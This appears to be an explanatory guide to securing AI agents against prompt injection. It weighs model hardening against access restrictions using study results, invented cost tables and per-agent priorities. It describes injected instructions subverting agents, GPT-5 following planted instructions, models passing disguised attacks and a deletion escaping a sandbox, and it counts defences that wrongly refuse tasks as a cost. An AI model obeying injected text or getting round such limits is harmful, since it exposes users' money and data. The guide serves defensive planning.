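Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* combines hardening and restriction. Code should have no more than two of these properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, notes the rule's similarity to the lethal trifecta. Under the browser rule, hardening can justify giving code more access, since a program written in a safe language may handle untrusted input with high privilege.

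In *The impact of memory safety on sandboxing*, Gaynor argues that sandboxing makes a breach less likely as well as less harmful, because it reduces the amount of other code that an attacker can reach and try to exploit. People usually credit safer code with the first effect and sandboxing only with the second. Removing an agent's web browser similarly reduces both the hostile content the agent reads and the ways it can send data out.

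### Where the comparison with browsers fails

A memory-safe language can enforce rules that prevent a whole class of bugs, whereas training a language model only makes certain failures less likely. For agents, the closest equivalent to a memory-safe language is a design such as CaMeL, in which ordinary software stops untrusted content from adding steps to a plan.

Old code gets safer as developers find and fix its bugs, but an AI model may not. A company that moves to a new model replaces the whole system at once, and the new one may be worse in some respects, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even an unchanged model becomes easier to subvert as attackers learn how to manipulate it.

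Isolation is harder too, because agents have to work across the boundaries that browsers enforce between sites. A shopping agent may read a recipe on one site and fill a basket on another. Parker says a subverted agent with unrestricted access would in effect bypass site isolation.

Google limits Chrome's agent to sites relevant to its task. In the full design, the agent can only read on some of these sites, and can also click or type on others. A separate checker that doesn't see untrusted web content must approve each new site. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. A hostile post on an approved site could still manipulate the agent, so Chrome also screens pages for injections and asks the user to confirm before steps such as payments.

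The main drawback of site isolation was that it used more memory, and people could browse much as before. Restricting an agent can stop it from finishing a task, so a company can't assume users will accept the restrictions as easily.

### Do safer models get more access?

People sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, which is known as risk compensation. Engineers may also do this deliberately. Chromium's rule lets safer code run with more privilege, and Vander Stoep hopes Android can recover some of the performance it gave up for security.

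The evidence that people loosen controls on agents as the agents become safer is suggestive at best. Most respondents in the survey Zorz reported said their organisations had relaxed approval rules within a year, and experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically more often than new ones. But agents became more capable over that year, and experienced users had learned what to expect, so neither finding shows that greater safety was the reason. A better test would show users different, randomly assigned attack success rates for the same agent and compare the permissions they granted.

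Granting more access to a safer model can be reasonable. Suppose a new model cuts the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the company then raises its payment cap from $5,000 to $50,000. The maximum expected loss per hostile message stays at $50, and the agent can do more work. But the worst single loss is ten times larger, and if attackers improve and bring the success rate back to 1%, the maximum expected loss rises to $500.

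Attack success rates can rise by that much or more, as they did for Opus 5 when Gray Swan used a stronger attacker, while a payment cap stays the same until somebody changes it. A company that widens an agent's access because of a test result should record which result it relied on and review the access when a stronger test comes out.

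## Working out where the next unit of effort should go

The accounts assistant's owner can now estimate how often attacks succeed, how much damage they do and what each defence costs. Combining these estimates shows which defence to pay for next. The figures for the assistant in this section are invented.

Suppose the assistant receives 100 hostile messages a year, each has a 1% chance of success, and each success costs $400,000. The company could halve the chance of success by hardening the assistant, or limit recipients and payments so that a success costs only $40,000.

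| Measures (invented figures) | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Hardening | 0.5% | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Limits | 1% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Hardening saves $200,000 if the company does it first, but only $20,000 once the limits are in place. The limits save $360,000 if they come first and $180,000 after hardening. Each measure removes a share of the remaining loss, so limits that remove 90% of the loss also reduce what hardening can save by 90%.

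A company therefore can't add up savings that two vendors have worked out separately. Here they would total $560,000, more than the expected loss of $400,000. With both measures in place, the remaining expected loss is $20,000 whichever comes first, but the order matters if the money runs out after one measure, or if the first makes the second no longer worth its price.

### One attacker who keeps trying

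That sum treats every success as a new loss. Someone who wants the customer file needs to succeed only once. Suppose this attacker makes 100 independent tries:

| Chance per try (invented) | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss at $400,000 | Expected loss at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | $398,000 | $39,800 |
| 2.5% | 92% | $368,000 | $36,800 |
| 0.5% | 39% | $158,000 | $15,800 |
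| 0.1% | 10% | $38,000 | $3,800 |

Halving the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 5% to 2.5%, saves only about $30,000, because an attacker who would have succeeded about five times still succeeds two or three times. With the chance still at 5%, limits that cut the damage to $40,000 would save about $358,000.

Hardening begins to pay when the attacker can no longer expect several successes. If *x* is the chance per try multiplied by the number of tries, the chance of at least one success is roughly 1 − e^(−x). Halving *x* lowers that chance by

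**e^(−x/2) − e^(−x)**

Halving the chance that each attack attempt succeeds lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by the most percentage points when *x*, the number of tries times the chance per try, is about 1.4. The overall chance then falls from 75% to 50%. With 100 tries, that means going from 1.4% per try to 0.7%. At much lower rates, halving the chance per try nearly halves the overall chance.

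The company can also reduce the number of tries. If it blocks the sender after ten tries, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. That is almost the same as if it had instead cut the chance per try tenfold.

The measured rates showed that real tries aren't independent, and extra tries help an attacker more against some defences than others. Aljumaily and colleagues used their results for the larger open model to calculate how often an attacker would succeed within ten tries, using the best type of attack against each defence. Against a warning in the model's instructions, the success rate rose from 77% on one try to 85% on ten. When the agent's software also marked outside text, it rose from 44% to 60%. Against the tightest task-specific rules, it stayed at 8%, because repeating an attack doesn't get it past a rule that forbids the action.

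These were fixed attacks, so the figures don't cover an attacker who looks for a gap in the rules. The figures do show why a company should test a defence over many attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds is likely to overestimate a defence.

### Counting the work a measure prevents

A defence that blocks useful work has a cost that doesn't appear on its invoice. The company can include it by comparing the net value of each possible set-up:

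**net value = value of tasks completed − cost of delays − price of the measures − expected loss**

A wrongly refused task counts as one the agent didn't complete. If the refusal also makes a payment late, the late fee belongs under delays.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 tasks a year and saves the clerk $10 on each. The limits cost $30,000 and send a tenth of the tasks back to the clerk. An injection filter costs $20,000, halves an injection's chance of success and wrongly blocks a quarter of the tasks. A more resistant model also halves that chance, but costs $10,000 extra and blocks no additional tasks. To keep the sum short, assume no delays.

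| Set-up (invented figures) | Value of tasks completed | Price of measures | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent with no measures | $100,000 | $0 | $400,000 | −$300,000 |
| Filter | $75,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | −$145,000 |
| Limits | $90,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Limits and filter | $65,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| Limits and more resistant model | $90,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

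The filter alone saves $200,000 in expected losses, but the company would still do better with no agent. Once the limits are in place, the filter costs more than it saves, but the more resistant model is worth buying. A comparison without the "no agent" row could make a bad deployment look like a success.

The company needs its own figures for the first column. It could get them like this:

1. Take a few hundred recent requests, including the awkward ones.
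2. Run each set-up on the same requests, several times, in a copy of the real systems.
3. Record which tasks the agent finishes, finishes late, gets wrong or wrongly refuses.
4. Put a price on each result, such as the clerk's time or a late-payment fee.
5. Repeat the runs with hostile content planted, and record both what the agent attempts and what takes effect.

Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If a set-up wrongly refuses 20 of 200 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%.

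Published figures are a poor guide to how much a defence will reduce task completion, because the effect can vary widely between sets of tasks. When Ma and colleagues tested Progent, software that checks tool calls against rules, it reduced task completion on AgentDojo by at most about 11 percentage points. On the more open-ended AgentDyn, the two models they tested completed 46.7% and 36.7% of tasks with no defence, but less than 7% each with Progent.

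### Hardening and restriction on the same tasks

Few studies test both approaches on the same tasks. Ma and colleagues make the broadest comparison, and their AgentDojo results include two small OpenAI models, one newer than the other. The attack columns below show the higher of the fixed and adaptive attack rates, since a real attacker could use either attack.

| Defence | Kind | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | Attack success |
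|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder of the user's request | Hardening | 68.4% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard filter | Hardening | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | Restriction | 63.2% | 8.2% | 73.7% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | Restriction | 59.6% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | Both | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

ROPE, by some of the same researchers, allows a sensitive value such as a payee only if it can trace that value back to the user.

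On the older model, the restrictions are clearly better than the reminder or the filter. But switching to GPT-5.4-mini reduces attack success almost as much as adding Progent to the older model, and the newer model completes more tasks. Adding a simple reminder to GPT-5.4-mini brings attack success close to Progent's level, with no measured loss of usefulness. The best defences on that model differ by only a handful of cases, too few to show which is safest. A stronger attacker would probably find more ways past the reminder than past Progent's rules.

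*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking for coding agents that ran shell commands in a sealed-off environment. It tested a version of Progent adapted to check the parts of each command against a list based on the user's task, and a simpler control built on CaMeL's principles. Across five models, neither control measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task-completion results. SecAlign's training, by contrast, lowered attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one.

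The way the study counted attacks partly explains this. A language model judged an attack successful if the injected text influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and the human reviewers who checked those judgements counted even unsuccessful attempts. An attack may therefore count as successful even when a restriction blocked the harmful command. Aljumaily and colleagues counted attempts and effects separately in their tests. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the two systems. The lost usefulness is harder to discount, and it suggests that checking free-form shell commands against a list is a poor way to restrict a coding agent.

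A restriction works best when the company knows exactly what must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, attackers tried to extract secrets that the researchers had placed in a model's input. Filtering the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Defences that relied on the model couldn't prevent all leaks, but combining them cut the severity of the worst leak to 0.10 on the study's scale, from 0.9 or more for each defence alone. So hardening can sometimes reduce the damage from a successful attack as well as the chance of one.

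Researchers still disagree about whether to emphasize hardening agents or restricting them. *SecPO* (2026) reports that training on simulated attacks protected a model against stronger attacks it had never seen, without making it less useful. It presents this as evidence against the view that models can't be relied on to be secure. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities argue that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. Both papers recommend combining the two approaches, so they disagree mainly about how much to expect from the model.

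### When the inputs are uncertain

The 1% success rate for attacks on the accounts assistant is a guess, and so is the claim that limits would reduce the damage to $40,000. A stronger attacker could succeed many times more often. The limits should hold for the recipients and payments they cover, but a successful attack through a path that nobody listed would still cost $400,000. The next table varies both assumptions.

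| Expected yearly loss (invented figures) | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Hardening that halves the chance | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Limits that cover every path | $4,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Limits that miss 5% of successful attacks | $5,800 | $58,000 | $580,000 |
| Limits that miss 20% of successful attacks | $11,200 | $112,000 | $1.12 million |

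The limits do better than this hardening in every column. Halving the chance of a successful attack would be the better choice only if the limits missed more than 44% of successful attacks. The company can therefore start work on the limits without knowing the success rate.

Better hardening would make the decision closer. If it cut the chance of a successful attack tenfold, the expected loss in the middle column would be $40,000, less than the loss with limits that miss 5% of successful attacks. But a stronger attacker could reverse that gain. Opus 5's measured attack success rate rose 34-fold against a stronger attacker, even though the model stayed the same.

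The share of attacks that get past the limits can also grow, because an attacker who finds an open path will keep using it. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker in full control of the model and scored the worst harm from 0 to 10. The average score was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 3.21 when that chance was 40%. The scores depend on the simulation, but they suggest that a few missing rules can undo much of a restriction's benefit. Some gaps appear only in tests on the real system, like the one that let a deletion on another drive get past Jing's sandbox.

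Looking for attack paths that the limits miss is therefore a separate use of the budget. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the limits miss 20% of those. Finding and closing enough gaps to cut the missed share to 5% would save $54,000 a year, while halving the success rate instead would save $56,000. The savings are nearly equal, so the company should do whichever costs less.

### Three agents, three orders of work

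The same reasoning gives different priorities for different agents:

| Order | Narrow internal agent | Coding agent with broad access | Consumer browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove tools and data the job doesn't need | Isolate the machine, its passwords and its network access | Choose or train the most resistant model |
| 2 | Limit recipients and payments, and separate reading from sending | Stop the agent from putting its own changes into the live product | Screen pages for injected instructions |
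| 3 | Test for missed paths | Choose a resistant model and test it in the company's own harness | Ask the user before payments, messages and password changes |
| 4 | Upgrade the model, and add a filter only if it pays | Add an action classifier | Offer narrower modes, such as browsing while logged out |

A narrow agent does a predictable job, so restricting it does little to reduce its usefulness. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested an agent that summarised e-mail. A single agent resisted 97.2% of 22,899 attacks, but 649 succeeded. Without changing the model, the researchers then split the work so that the agent reading the mail had no tool for sending any. Only two of the 649 attacks still worked, and neither worked when the reading agent could pass on only fixed fields such as the sender and a summary. Some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second try even without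 the split, so its effect may be a little smaller than these figures suggest.

A coding agent's tasks vary too much for anyone to list the commands it may run. The company can instead limit what the commands can affect, by keeping live passwords and data off the machine and requiring someone else to approve its changes.

Written instructions are easy to add but can't replace those limits. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly telling the model to follow only the user's task cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But when Jing told three models to require approval before anything dangerous, Claude Opus 5 still let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These counts treat asking for approval as letting the attack through, so a deployment with a careful human approver should do better.

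A company should test the product it will use, because the harness also affects whether attacks work. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models, only 102 of 456 worked again. Chance explains some of that drop, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded.

A consumer browser agent has to visit sites its user has never heard of, so restricting it to a short list of approved sites would remove much of its value. Hardening therefore comes first here, and the developer can spread its cost across all users. In the open-ended tasks that Li and colleagues designed, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model completed 55% of tasks when no attack was present, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded. Progent kept attack success below 2% but left most of the tasks undone. Even against these fixed attacks, a 9% success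 rate would be too high for an agent that could spend money unchecked, so the agent still needs a confirmation step before the few actions that could do serious harm.

### Choosing a stronger model or withholding the task

A deployer should pay for a more resistant model when it has already made the cheap cuts to the agent's access and the new model would reduce expected losses by more than its extra price. After those cuts, the accounts assistant's expected loss is $40,000 a year, so a model that halves an attack's chance of success is worth at most an extra $20,000 a year for security. If the new model also completes more tasks, the company can add the value of that work to this figure.

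A "stronger" model has to mean one that is harder to subvert, and Dziemian and colleagues found that general model rankings don't show this. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often followed planted instructions as if they were a necessary part of the job.

The company should withhold a task from the agent if even the best affordable set-up has a negative net value, or if a single failure could close the business, regardless of the average net value. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. When the possible loss is too large for an organisation's readiness to handle it, the best amount of AI to deploy is zero. The model uses average losses, so a company that especially fears a large loss should stop at a smaller possible loss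 than the model suggests.

The company can withhold a single task and still use the agent for others. Suppose the accounts assistant could also process 200 requests a year to change suppliers' bank details, saving the clerk $10 on each, or $2,000 in total. Suppose also that one request a year is forged, the assistant has a 10% chance of accepting it, and the company would lose $50,000 if it did. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the clerk should keep that task unless a check costing less than $2,000 a year can remove nearly all the risk.

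### Signs that an allocation has gone stale

OpenAI advises companies to review an agent when it gains new tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. Other changes can also make an old calculation wrong. The company should redo its sums when:

- A stronger attack test raises the success rate that the company relied on.
- The provider changes the model, its fallback or the harness, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.
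- An update gives an existing tool a new action or destination.
- Users start giving broader instructions, such as "deal with the new mail" instead of "pay this invoice".
- An incident, test or log shows a path that isn't on the company's list.
- People approve nearly every request without reading it, or move work to tools with fewer controls.
- Wrong refusals increase, or the agent starts doing more valuable work, so each refusal costs more.
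- The agent gains access to more money or more sensitive data under a limit that nobody has revised.
- A task the company withheld becomes safer to delegate, for example because the bank now checks the payee's name.
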